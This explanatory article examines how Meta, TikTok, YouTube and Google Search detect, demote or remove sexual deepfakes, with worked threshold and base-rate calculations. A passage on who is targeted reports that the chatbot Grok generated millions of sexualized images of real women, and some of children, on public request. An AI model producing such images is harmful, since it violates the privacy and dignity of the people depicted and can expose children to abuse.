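# How platforms decide whether to downrank sexual deepfakes, and why they often fail

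## Sexual deepfakes and the choices open to a platform

A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. It typically shows a nude or a sex scene that never took place, with the face of a classmate, a politician or an actor. People come across sexual deepfakes on everyday services such as social networks, video platforms and search engines. Each service can leave an item alone, delete it and block every copy, or do something in between. One middle option is downranking, or demotion, in which the service keeps the item available but places it lower in results or recommends it to fewer people.

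Other sexual material can look much like a sexual deepfake. A leaked private photograph is real, and the wrong is in sharing it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) includes both leaked photographs and sexual deepfakes. Consensual adult content shows people who agreed to appear. Döring and Le (2026) distinguish deepfakes of a particular individual from purely synthetic AI images, which resemble no real person. A performer may also publish sexual AI images of herself, which harm no one.

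*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) counts AI-made intimate images of children as child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to possess in many countries. Children cannot consent, so nobody needs to ask whether they did, as they might with an adult. The paper also explains that many campaigners reject the popular phrase "deepfake pornography" because the word "pornography" suggests consent.

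### Who the images show

Around 7% of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States have experienced AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, according to a survey of more than 7,200 people reported in Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The survey found that 10.2% of men had experienced it, compared with 3.8% of women, though women described worse effects, including fear for their safety. A study of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18, reported in Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026), similarly found that boys were more likely than girls to be targeted when AI was involved, although girls suffered more online sexual victimisation overall.

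Searches of the open web show nearly the reverse. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. "Associated with" is a broad category. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 people, 46 of them women, but only eight, all women, had manipulated sexual imagery online at the time. Others appeared on pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, or only in leftover search records.

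The surveys and the audits probably measure different things. The adult survey included threats to release an image, and much of that abuse may happen in private messages, while the auditors could see only public websites. Ranking applies to public content, where the targets are overwhelmingly women.

Not all targets of sexual deepfakes are famous. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied images that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made in public conversations in February and March 2026. Of the targets, 80.9% presented as feminine and 22.7% seemed to be private individuals. The second figure is unreliable because the AI model that sorted targets by public role agreed with human judgement only 52% of the time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of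 women and children* (2026) that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them showed children. The estimate is not a count of sexual deepfakes, because "sexualized" is a broader category.

### What a platform can do

The table runs roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Action | Who can still see the item |
|---|---|
| Leave up | Everyone the poster allows, plus any strangers to whom the service recommends it |
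| Label or age-gate | Everyone, after a notice; with an age-gate, adults only |
| Exclude from recommendations | Followers, and anyone who visits the profile or has the link |
| Demote | The same people as before, but lower in their feeds or results, so fewer of them meet it |
| De-index | Anyone who has the address or browses the site; the search engine no longer leads there |
| Remove | Nobody on that service; copies elsewhere stay up |
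| Remove and block copies | Nobody on that service, and software stops later uploads of the same image |

The order is not strict, because excluding a post from recommendations reduces its reach among strangers more than a mild demotion does but leaves followers' feeds unchanged. A search engine has fewer options than a social network because it does not host the page and cannot delete it. Even if the host deletes a page, it can remain in the search index. Shultz found that Google still returned 47 records from a seized deepfake site more than a month after the seizure.

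Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses several of these steps in its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* standard. It removes images of visible genitals, whether photographed or computer-generated, shows near-nudity only to adults, and puts a warning label on some medical images. Meta also reduces the distribution of some posts in feeds, and States United's *Social Media Policies* lists this step among the company's responses to false claims about elections.

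### One image, from upload to review

Suppose someone uploads a realistic picture that appears to show a former classmate half-dressed in a bedroom. She never posed for it, and she has no account on the platform.

At upload, the platform can ask whether AI made the picture, and its software can check the file for metadata recording its origin. Either could lead to a label, but this uploader doesn't answer and the file has no such metadata.

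Next, the platform runs a hash check. Software computes a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image, and compares it with a hash bank, a list of codes for known images. If the codes match, the platform removes the image immediately. The Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against Meta's content decisions, explained in 2024 that Meta keeps banks of images its reviewers have already found to break its rules. The classmate's picture is new, so it has no match in the bank.

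A classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category such as nudity, then scores the picture. A very high score can trigger automatic removal, while a middling one might lead the platform to age-gate the item or queue it for human review. This picture shows little outright nudity, and its score is middling.

The score also affects ranking. The recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed, can push the picture down or keep it away from strangers. Demotion happens at this stage, when no person has looked at the picture or asked who the woman is.

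Two days later a friend of hers sees and reports it. The friend has to pick a category from a menu, and the options vary by platform. In May 2026 Indicator, a news outlet, found that Bluesky's form lists "Adult deepfake content", while Apple's form for reporting an app offers only "pornography". The platform then decides whether a person should look at the report, and how soon.

Human review is the only stage at which someone chooses among all the actions in the table with the friend's account available. A reviewer who removes the picture can add its hash to the bank, so that the earlier check catches the next copy. If the classmate had reported the picture herself, US law would give the platform 48 hours to take it down. A search engine may also have found the page by then, and the company that runs it decides separately what to show people who search for her name.

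Meta's review of one sexualized video stalled at nearly every stage. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's automated system flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread. No reviewer looked at it then, or after two users reported it for pornography and one of them appealed. The user who appealed then told the Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had since closed her account. Meta's specialists examined the post only after the Board raised it, and they left it up for adults. The Board ordered its removal in June 2026, about nine months after the upload.

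### Four questions, two of them outside the image

To know that an item is a sexual deepfake, a platform has to answer four questions:

1. Is it sexual?
2. Is it synthetic?
3. Is the person real and identifiable?
4. Did that person consent?

A platform can largely tell from the image itself whether it is sexual, though the line varies by rule and by community. Meta told the Board that it treats a woman in lingerie as nearly nude under its NCII rule but not under its ordinary nudity rule. Nudity classifiers would also miss some harmful fakes. Experts whom the Board consulted said that in some conservative communities, a fake of a fully clothed woman out with men can lead to forced marriage or violence.

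Pixels and metadata can also suggest that an image is synthetic, but platforms can miss these signals. When the Instagram clip was posted, Meta was not yet reading origin metadata in videos at scale, and the uploader did not declare that the clip was synthetic, so it carried no AI label.

Judging whether a picture shows a real person depends on recognising her. A friend can do this at once, but a reviewer in another country may be unable to tell a real stranger from an invented face. Fontana and colleagues had this problem even under good conditions. Three of them labelled the same 200 Grok conversations and mostly agreed, but one source of disagreement was whether the picture showed a real person. Facial recognition could in principle help, but the Board considered it and decided against it because of privacy, surveillance and bias.

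An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented, since the same picture could be a woman's own post or an attack on her. Fontana and colleagues had to rely on the wording of the requests, which they call a proxy. In 1,469 confirmed cases the user wrote about someone else, and in 57 the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Platforms use proxies as well. Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, three things can show a lack of consent: a vengeful context, such as a caption; an independent source, such as the police or the press; or a report from the person in the image or someone of the same name.

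In the Instagram case, Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it, but she had closed her account. Without a report from her, Meta also saw no sign that she was "a real person", so the missing report counted against her on identity as well as consent.

The Board wanted Meta to treat AI-generated sexual impersonation of a real person as a sign of non-consent in itself, and to let people name trusted friends who could report for them. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), Meta answered that AI-made near-nudity does not always mean a lack of consent, since people sometimes share such images of themselves, and that it cannot verify at scale whether a reporter speaks for the person shown. The first objection does not apply, because the Board had asked only about impersonation, and someone who posts an AI image of herself is not impersonating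 anyone. But under the Board's rule, platforms would have to establish identity instead of judging consent, and identifying a stranger from their face is as hard as before. Meta's concern about false reports is stronger, because a malicious user could use them to take down a performer's legitimate work.

### What a ban leaves to ranking

Social media platforms typically prohibit AI-generated intimate media of people who did not consent, and typically enforce this rule as they do any other, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules. Their policies therefore call for removing any item they have confirmed is a sexual deepfake. When a platform demotes a sexual deepfake instead, it has usually not identified it as one, and has only a classifier score, an unreviewed report, or a general suspicion that the item is too sexual to recommend.

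How often that happens depends on the platform's other rules. Facebook and Instagram remove explicit sexual imagery by default, partly because Meta cannot be sure of consent or age, so a fully explicit fake breaks their rules simply by being explicit. The fakes that get through are the suggestive ones, such as the woman in the tight dress. On a service that allows adult content, even the most explicit fake looks just like lawful posts, and the platform has to settle the question of consent before its ban applies.

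For an item in that state, demotion has some advantages. It is quick and reversible, and if the platform makes a mistake, a consenting performer loses some of her audience but keeps her post. Meta's fear of false reports is also a weaker argument against demoting a post temporarily while someone checks it than against deleting it.

The Board's reasons for rejecting milder measures still apply. It argued that a label is not enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the image as well as from their believing it, and that an age-gate does little to stop the image circulating. Demotion reduces viewing, but how much that helps depends on who still sees the image. For a private person, the viewers who matter most may be a few dozen classmates, colleagues and relatives, who can send each other the link without a recommender system.

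## How recommendation feeds score sexual posts: Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta, TikTok and YouTube each delete some sexual posts, keep others but limit who comes across them, and treat the rest like any other post. Software usually makes the first decision, at or soon after upload, when the person shown probably doesn't know the post exists.

### What each company removes and what it stops recommending

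TikTok's main feed, For You, mostly shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, so few strangers will see a video that TikTok bars from it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, contains the rules that took effect in September 2025. TikTok replaced those rules on 24 September 2026. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of rule changes, recorded the advance notice in August. The Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026), in *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*, described the new version as clearer in wording and structure, so some details below may have changed.

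Under its 2025 rules, TikTok removes nudity and sexual activity, even in drawings, with limited exceptions for art, fiction, documentaries and sex education. It also removes "image-based sexual abuse", which covers intimate images "(real or edited)" possessed, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. A sexual deepfake fits that definition whether or not TikTok can tell that AI made it. In a separate section on AI-generated and heavily edited content, TikTok bans sexualised depictions and any use of a private person's likeness without consent.

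TikTok leaves up a milder group of posts but hides them from under-18s and keeps them out of the For You feed. These include nearly nude adults, intimate kissing, and "sexualized framing", meaning camera angles or editing that dwell on clothed intimate parts of the body. The Instagram clip of the woman in the tight dress would probably have fallen into this group. TikTok may also make such posts harder to find in search, and its 2024 rules allowed it to stop recommending an account altogether if it kept posting them.

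A 2025 TikTok rule bars realistic content from For You if it could harm a private person and "isn't yet confirmed" to be AI-generated or heavily edited. If TikTok then confirms that AI made the content, its ban on using a private person's likeness applies and the content should come down.

Meta has two ways of limiting a post's reach. The older and simpler one is to stop recommending it. Under Facebook's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020), some content "is still allowed on our platforms" but will not appear where Facebook suggests content from accounts people don't follow. Instagram gives the example of a sexually suggestive post, which followers still see in their feeds but which may not appear in search results or in Explore, the page of suggested posts. Under its guidelines for accounts, Instagram also doesn't recommend some accounts at all, such as those that have repeatedly bought likes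 or that Meta has banned from advertising.

Meta can also demote a post in the feeds of people who follow the poster. According to Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards*, the company does this to posts that its systems predict break the rules, and removes them if it confirms a violation. The list of covered topics includes adult nudity but not the policy that bans non-consensual intimate imagery, although Meta presents the list as incomplete. Any demotion of a suspected deepfake would therefore most likely depend on its nudity score. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) adds that the size of the demotion varies with the system's confidence and with how often the poster has broken the rules before, so a first-time offender's post may be demoted less.

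Meta treats posts that come close to breaking its rules differently from posts that break them. According to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, in October 2023 Meta replaced its general guideline on demoting "borderline" content with personalised ranking. A photo of someone in a sexually suggestive pose is now less visible to people who prefer not to see such photos. This is a sensible way to spare those viewers, but it does almost nothing against deepfakes, because the people who want to look at a fake of a real woman are the ones doing the harm, and the change doesn't affect their feeds.

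Teenagers get a stricter default. According to Meta's *Helping Teens See Age-Appropriate Content*, the company checked its rules for teenagers against film ratings for ages 13 and over, and accepts that they will still see some suggestive posts, as they would in a film.

YouTube judges the whole video, not just bare skin. Under its *Nudity and sexual content policies*, it weighs whether breasts, buttocks or genitals are the focal point, clothed or not, whether the setting suggests sex, whether the pose is meant to arouse, and how long the image stays on screen. It also considers whether minimal clothing would be acceptable in public, so it may treat swimwear and underwear differently. All these criteria measure how sexual a video is, so a deepfake of someone who never consented could be rated the same as a video of a consenting performer.

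YouTube takes consent into account through complaints. In 2024 it opened its privacy complaint process to people whose face or voice AI has imitated. The person shown normally has to file the complaint, and YouTube then considers factors such as whether the video is realistic, whether viewers could identify the person and whether it is parody. YouTube has also limited recommendations of what it calls borderline content since 2019, but it introduced that measure for misleading videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures, rather than for sexual ones.

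### Two thresholds and the costs behind them

In a simplified model, a classifier's score is the probability that a post is abusive. The platform removes posts that score above a high threshold, demotes those that score between that and a lower threshold, and does nothing to the rest.

TikTok and Meta both work roughly like this, though neither discloses the scores at which it acts. TikTok automatically removes a post when its system has "a high degree of confidence", mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity, and sends less certain cases to human moderators. Meta demotes a post that it predicts breaks its rules and removes the post if the violation is confirmed.

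The right place for the thresholds depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *M* be the cost of missing a deepfake, which then stays up with its full reach, and *W* the cost of wrongly removing a lawful post. Demotion is a partial version of both mistakes. Let *r* be the share of a deepfake's harm that remains after demotion, and *d* the cost of demoting a lawful post as a share of the cost of removing it. If a post has probability *p* of being abusive, the expected costs are:

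| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave up | *p* × *M* |
| Demote | *p* × *r* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *W* |
| Remove | (1 − *p*) × *W* |

Removing a post is better than leaving it up when *p*, the chance that it is abusive, is greater than *W* ÷ (*M* + *W*), where *M* is the harm of missing a deepfake and *W* is the harm of wrongly removing a post. If, for illustration, a missed deepfake is 20 times as bad as a wrongly removed post, a platform that can only remove posts or leave them up should remove anything with more than a 1-in-21 chance (about 5%) of being abusive.

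Suppose the platform can also demote posts, and that demotion halves the harm of a deepfake (*r* = 0.5) and harms a lawful poster a tenth as much as removal (*d* = 0.1). The platform should then demote posts that score at least about 1% and remove those that score at least about 8%. Adding demotion helps victims whose deepfakes score between 1% and 5%, which would otherwise have kept their full reach, but hurts victims whose deepfakes score between 5% and 8%, which would otherwise have been removed.

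Demotion is worth using at some scores only if *r* and *d* add up to less than 1. That may well be true for a famous actor, if a fake of her spreads mainly because a feed recommends it to strangers. It may not be true for the classmate in the bedroom picture, because demotion might leave 95% of the harm in place. If *d* is 0.1, the sum is then 1.05, and the platform should go back to removing posts at a score of 5%.

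A threshold of 5% or 8% looks low next to TikTok's "high degree of confidence". With the same *r* and *d*, a platform that removed only posts at least 95% likely to be abusive would be acting as if deleting one lawful post were more than ten times as bad as leaving a deepfake up.

Some of that caution is reasonable. A classifier's score is rarely a true probability, and a platform with enough reviewers can have a person check a doubtful post instead of deleting it automatically. But the platform also judges how bad each kind of mistake is. If it misses a deepfake, most of the harm falls on the woman pictured, who may not even be a user. A creator whose post disappears can complain to the company and take their audience elsewhere.

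### Ten million uploads a day

Sexual deepfakes make up such a small share of uploads that even a good classifier's flags are mostly wrong.

Suppose people upload 10 million items a day and 1 in 10,000 is abusive. That makes 1,000 abusive items and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 950 of the abusive items and wrongly flag 99,990 of the harmless ones, so only 0.94% of its flags would be right.

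If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would delete more than 36 million harmless posts a year. If it sent everything to reviewers instead, at 30 seconds per item, it would need over a hundred people working eight-hour shifts to review one day's flags, and 30 seconds is not long enough to find out whether the person shown consented.

The platform can do better with two thresholds. Suppose that at a stricter score the classifier still catches 600 of the 1,000 abusive items and wrongly flags only about 1 harmless item in 10,000. The platform removes these and demotes everything else that the classifier flagged at the looser setting:

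| Action | Abusive items | Harmless items | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% |
| Demote | 350 | 98,990 | 0.35% |
| Leave alone | 50 | 9,899,010 | 0.0005% |

Most of the removals are still mistakes. For 95% of removals to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 32 of the nearly 10 million harmless items, or about 3 in a million. TikTok therefore has good reason to limit automatic removal to clear-cut violations. Nudity is far more common than sexual deepfakes, and a service that bans nudity can delete it without checking whether the person shown consented.

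If the platform demotes the posts in the middle row instead of removing them, nearly 99,000 harmless posters lose some of their audience, and 350 abusive posts reach fewer people but stay online. If demotion does a tenth as much harm to a harmless poster as removal, the total harm to these posters equals that of about 9,900 wrongful removals. If demotion halves the harm from each abusive post, victims benefit as much as they would from the removal of 175 deepfakes. Demotion is therefore worthwhile only if one deepfake is at least 57 times as bad as one wrongly removed post. At the 20-to-1 ratio in the earlier example, the platform should take no action on these posts.

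A 57-to-1 tradeoff seems fair for a fake nude of a real person, but much less so for a suggestive picture that may not show a real person. A classifier that scores only nudity can't separate the two.

A classifier's flag is much more likely to be right when a user has already reported the post. Suppose 1 in 20 reported posts is abusive. Out of 10,000 reported posts, the same classifier catches 475 of the 500 abusive ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are right. The improvement comes from users' reports, which raise the share of abusive posts among those the classifier checks. The two reports on the tight-dress clip gave Meta this kind of information.

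### What the published figures measure

Platforms publish figures that sound like accuracy rates but measure something else. TikTok told California that in 2024 it took down over 96% of the content removed by automation before anyone had viewed it. That figure measures speed and leaves out abusive videos that the software missed. It also counts a harmless video as a success if the software wrongly deleted it before anyone saw it.

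In *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines*, TikTok's head of trust and safety, Grover (2025), reported that automation finds and takes down over 85% of the content the company removes, and that appeal rates have held steady. The steady appeal rate is mildly reassuring, because a sudden rise in wrongful removals would probably increase it. But it would also stay steady if the software had always made many mistakes and most people had never appealed.

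Outside evidence on nudity detection is more concrete. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) identified over 3,000 pornographic adverts that Meta had approved within a year, and found that Meta removed the same images when ordinary accounts posted them. So Meta's detection worked on these explicit images, but Meta did not apply it to the adverts. The investigation covered blatant pornography, the easiest case to detect, so its results can't be extended to half-dressed fakes.

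TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion AI-generated videos, according to 黃, using content credentials (metadata that records a file's origin), creators' own declarations and invisible watermarks. All of these methods depend on the tool or the uploader having marked the video, and someone who posts a fake of an ex-partner has good reason not to declare it. The count doesn't measure how many unmarked AI videos TikTok fails to recognise.

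### Why a perfect AI-image detector would not settle consent

Even a detector that perfectly identified AI-made images could not separate abusive images from harmless ones. It would correctly label a leaked private photograph as real, missing one case of abuse. It would label a performer's AI image of herself, a picture of an invented woman and a fake of the classmate as AI-made, grouping another case of abuse with two harmless images.

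The detector would also be of little use in enforcing TikTok's rule on image-based sexual abuse, which covers both real and edited images and depends on consent.

A platform can avoid having to judge whether the person depicted consented by writing a broader rule. TikTok's ban on sexualised AI depictions has no exception for people who agreed, so a reliable AI detector and a reliable nudity classifier would be enough to enforce most of it. Meta also avoids the question by removing explicit imagery by default, a policy that its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also describes. These rules remove harmless posts by consenting adults, and services that allow adult content can't adopt them without removing what their users come for.

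Broad rules also fail when an image is only suggestive, because banning every picture of a real person that might be suggestive would remove a large share of ordinary holiday photos. The platform therefore has to leave most such pictures up and decide what to do about the doubtful ones.

### Lawful posts that platforms restricted by mistake

Meta allows some nudity, including in images of protest, breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. Its software has sometimes missed these exceptions, as when it automatically removed a post about breast cancer symptoms that Meta later restored. In January 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta to get better at recognising text laid over an image, since the words often make the medical purpose clear. Meta promised more training data, and human review where its automation was less confident, which amounts to raising the threshold for automatic removal.

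Human reviewers make mistakes too. An Oversight Board decision covers two posts that Meta removed, from India and Brazil, one of which raised concern about the harassment of women on public transport. Two users reported that post, and after human review Meta took it down as a "creepshot", a sexualised picture taken without the subject's knowledge. Both posters appealed and lost. Meta restored the posts, with an age limit and a warning screen, only after the Board chose the cases. The Board found that one qualified as awareness-raising and that the other fell under an exception for body contours visible through clothing. These mistakes matter for sexual deepfakes because the creepshot rule, like the deepfake rule, depends on what the person shown agreed to.

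These errors affect some groups more than others. Rock & Art's *The body as "policy risk"* recounts how, in March 2023, a Brazilian political party posted a picture of Yanomami women in traditional clothing to praise action against illegal mining on their land, and Meta removed it under its nudity rules. *#SEGGSED*, an essay on sex and censorship on TikTok, describes sex educators who lost videos under the nudity rules while fully clothed, at a time when videos of thin young white women doing hip-thrusting dances in bikinis were all over the app. TikTok's 2025 rules allow sex education and traditional dress, which addresses part of the problem, at least on paper.

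Mistaken demotion is harder to document than mistaken removal because the post stays up. Don't Delete Art, a campaign for artists, warns in *Tips for Posting Art* that Meta seems to treat nudes as "sexually suggestive" even when the artist has properly covered them up, and is likely to downrank them. Artists have also noticed that their work can get recommended when unrelated accounts repost it, but rarely when they post it themselves. The campaign suspects this is because frequent posts of this kind can make a whole account less likely to appear in recommendations. That explanation fits Meta's published rules, but artists can't see the ranking decisions behind the pattern.

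These cases don't give an error rate, because the Oversight Board picks its cases and campaigners collect the stories that people bring to them. The cases mainly show which kinds of posts get caught: medical images, art, Indigenous dress, and warnings about sexual harassment.

### The case for demoting a doubtful post, and the case against

Demotion is reversible and treats lawful posters less harshly than deletion does, but the best argument for it is speed. If strangers would otherwise share an image thousands of times in its first hours, demoting it could prevent much of the harm before anyone decides whether the person shown consented.

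Uploaders may never find out that a platform has stopped recommending their post. TikTok notifies people when it removes a video and tells them why, but when it bars a video from For You, they have to turn on analytics and use the Analytics menu to see the reason or appeal. In December 2022, Meta announced tools that show which Instagram posts are eligible for recommendation, but only for professional accounts.

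Even someone who reads Meta's rules closely may misunderstand them. In October 2024 Meta corrected its list of demotions because it had not demoted fake accounts since 2022, a change missing from its log. It had also stopped demoting links to pages with sexual or shocking content in June 2022. Meta deserves some credit for keeping a public log, but outsiders depend on it to find out what the ranking system does.

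A demotion is even less visible to the person shown, who gets no notice that the platform suspected a picture of her, and the fake stays on the poster's profile. Keeping a post out of recommendations can also achieve little when the audience is local. TikTok keeps everything posted by under-16s out of For You, so a 15-year-old who posts a fake of a teacher reaches no strangers through that feed, but the poster's followers may well include the teacher's pupils.

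Demotion can also make it less likely that anyone will check the post. TikTok sends some videos with high view counts to human moderators for another review. A demoted video gets fewer views, so it may never qualify for that review, and fewer people who might recognise the woman and report it will see it. The platform can then remain unsure about the image indefinitely, even though the demotion was meant to give it time to decide.

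TikTok's filing describes an alternative that could suit the worst cases. When TikTok's software finds a possible violation at upload but can't decide, moderators look at the video, and TikTok posts it if they find nothing wrong. Holding the video back fully protects the person shown during the check, but delays the uploader. This would be far too slow for the nearly 100,000 harmless items in the example, but a platform could hold back only realistic, sexual images of people who seem to be private individuals, and demote the rest with a deadline for review.

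## Google Search: demoting sites and cleaning up searches for a name

A feed shows people posts they did not ask for, so a platform can limit a deepfake's reach by not recommending it. A search engine has less freedom to hold back results, because users ask it for something specific. Someone who searches for an actress's name and "deepfake" may want the fakes or articles about them, and Google has to guess which.

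In January 2024 NBC News searched for the names of 36 famous women, each with the word "deepfakes". NBC Chicago reported that abusive images or links to abusive videos appeared in the top results for 34 of the names on Google and 35 on Microsoft's Bing. More than half of the top results led to one popular deepfake site or a competitor. Two months later the columnist Nicholas Kristof, in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), described a single search in which explicit videos involving female celebrities made up seven of the top ten video results on Google, all ten on Bing and none on Yahoo.

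NBC had switched safe search off and searched specifically for deepfakes, so its test showed what people found when they went looking. For someone who isn't famous, what an employer would see after typing only her name probably matters more, and the test didn't cover that.

### What Google changed in July 2024

On 31 July 2024, Google announced a set of measures in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, written by product manager Higham (2024). Some start only when the person shown asks for help, while the others change the ranking whether or not anyone has complained.

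Google had taken removal requests for years. Its policy on fake imagery at the time required that the person be identifiable, that the image falsely show her as nude or in a sexually explicit situation, and that someone had distributed it without her consent. Google reviewed only the URLs that she or an authorised representative submitted. The requester told Google who she was and that she hadn't consented, which Google can't determine from the image. But the tight-dress video on Instagram probably wouldn't have qualified, since the woman in it was neither nude nor in an explicit scene.

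An approved request removes the page from Google's search results but not from the web, so the Revenge Porn Helpline's *How to remove content from appearing in online searches* advises victims to first ask the website to remove the content, if they can.

Since a 2024 update, when Google removes an image at a victim's request, it also looks for duplicates and removes those. Before that, victims had to flag every web address, according to NBC Connecticut's *Google announces steps to combat nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes*. Google was not scanning for new deepfakes, according to the same article. A second fake of the same woman, made from a different photograph, is not a duplicate, so she would have to find and report it.

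The more powerful addition covers images she has never seen. After a successful request, Google also aims to filter all explicit results from similar searches about her, so it does not have to work out which are fake. This is right for most private people, because nobody has a good reason to find explicit pictures under their name. But an adult performer who reports one fake could lose her own work from searches for her name, and the same could happen if another woman with her name makes a request. Google now lets people choose whether they want the filter.

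Google makes the ranking changes without waiting for a request. When someone is clearly searching for sexual deepfakes of a named person, Google tries to put "high-quality, non-explicit content", such as news articles, at the top "when it's available". This favours famous people, because the press has written plenty about deepfakes of pop stars and politicians. There are no articles about the classmate in the bedroom picture for Google to rank higher.

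If Google has removed many fake explicit images from a site, it also ranks the site's other pages lower, much as it does with piracy sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024) compared the old and new versions of Google's guide to its ranking systems. The old version already listed many removals of non-consensual explicit imagery as a possible reason to demote a site, and the new one added fake content. Both used the word "may", and neither gave a number of removals.

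### What the 70% figure measured

Higham wrote that the updates Google had made that year had "reduced exposure to explicit image results on these types of queries by over 70%", referring to searches that specifically seek such fakes and include a person's name. Google measured the reduction itself and did not publish its data, method or baseline.

Google's claim is narrow. It covers image results, while Kristof had complained about video results and NBC about links to videos as well as images. Google also counted explicit results of any kind, so showing fewer consensual nude scenes would improve the figure as much as showing fewer fakes. Google did not define "exposure", which could mean the number of explicit images on the results page or the number that users scrolled far enough to see.

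An overall fall in views also doesn't show who benefited. Suppose searches for famous women produced 10,000 views of explicit images a day and searches for private women produced 100. If Google cut views from searches for famous women by 71% and did nothing for private women, the total would still fall by just over 70%. Something like this may have happened, because the news-first rule depends on there being news coverage to show, but Google has published no breakdown that would confirm it or rule it out.

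Traffic figures from outside Google show a smaller fall. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024), which drew on a Bloomberg report, Google confirmed in May 2024 that it was ranking such content lower. In the first ten days of that month, US desktop visits from search were 21% below their average over the previous six months for the largest deepfake site and 25% below for the second-largest. The data covered all search engines, though Google handles 80% to 90% of searches by some estimates.

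This is consistent with the 70% figure, because the drop in traffic came before the July announcement and includes every kind of search that can lead to a deepfake site, such as a search for the site's own name. But a victim would care more about how many people reached the fakes, and that number initially fell by a fifth to a quarter.

Search demotion also does nothing to stop people who already know where to go. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analysed visits to the ten most popular nudification sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Direct visits made up 52.5%, unpaid search results 25%, and links from other websites 16%. If demotion cut visits from unpaid search by 70% and nobody found another route, total visits would fall by only 17.5%. Those sites sell tools rather than host galleries of fakes, so the split for deepfake sites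 could differ. The calculation also understates the role of search, since some of the people who now visit directly must have first found the site through a search engine.

### Why site demotion suits specialist sites

NBC's test suggests why Google acted against sites as well as individual pages. When one site and its competitors supply more than half of the top results, demoting a few sites cleans up many searches, including those for women who have never filed a request.

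Early signs suggest that demotion worked on the largest site. Its visibility in Google had dropped by about 40% by 1 August 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's reading of a chart from Semrush, a company that estimates how prominently sites rank. The drop had been 11% in May. Both figures are one company's estimates for one site, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. The site closed in 2025, so nobody can check how it would rank under the current rules.

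Demoting a whole site makes sense only when nearly everything on it is abusive. For example, if a specialist site has 50,000 pages and 95% of them are deepfakes, demoting it lowers 47,500 abusive pages and 2,500 others. If a general video site has 50 million pages and 50,000 of them are deepfakes, demoting it also lowers 49.95 million harmless pages, or 999 for each deepfake. A search engine could not sensibly demote the general site, even though it has more deepfakes.

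Google would also have trouble deciding when removals should trigger a demotion. A huge site draws many removals because of its size, so a rule based on the number of removals would demote it. If Google divided that number by the size of the site, the huge site would keep its good ranking, and a deepfake hosted there would benefit. Higham wrote only that having "a lot of pages" removed is a strong signal of low quality. Google has not published how it adjusts for size, but in practice it has to deal with mixed sites page by page, which again means waiting for removal requests.

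Relying on removal requests is a weakness even with sites that specialize in deepfakes, because Google only receives them when victims find their images and fill in a form. A site full of fakes of private women who don't know about them will draw few removals, and a new site starts with none.

### Consensual nudity under the same name

Higham gave the example of an actor who has filmed real nude scenes and also appears in deepfakes. Both are explicit and come up in searches for the actor's name. Higham called telling them apart "a technical challenge for search engines" and promised "ongoing improvements", without describing a method.

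Google has some clues that don't require it to judge the image, such as the site's record of removals. The wording of the search is probably a better clue, because someone who types an actor's name with a film title is more likely to want the film than someone who types it with "deepfake". Pushing down every explicit result for the second search does the actor little harm, since few people look for her real scenes that way. It also lets Google avoid judging the images in the searches where fakes matter most.

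The difficulty returns when someone searches for the actor's name and "nude". That person might be looking for the film or might not care whether the pictures are real. Google can't simply hide all the explicit results, and it can't judge consent from the images alone, so it still relies on the actor to say what she consented to. She can report the fake and decline the filter on similar searches so that her own scenes stay in the results.

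### Easier requests, and hashes from StopNCII

In February 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) announced that people could report an image from the search page by clicking on it and choosing "It shows a sexual image of me". They can report several images at once and track their requests in one place. According to Google's help page, the form asks whether the image is real or AI-generated and offers two optional protections, one against duplicates and one that filters related images from similar searches.

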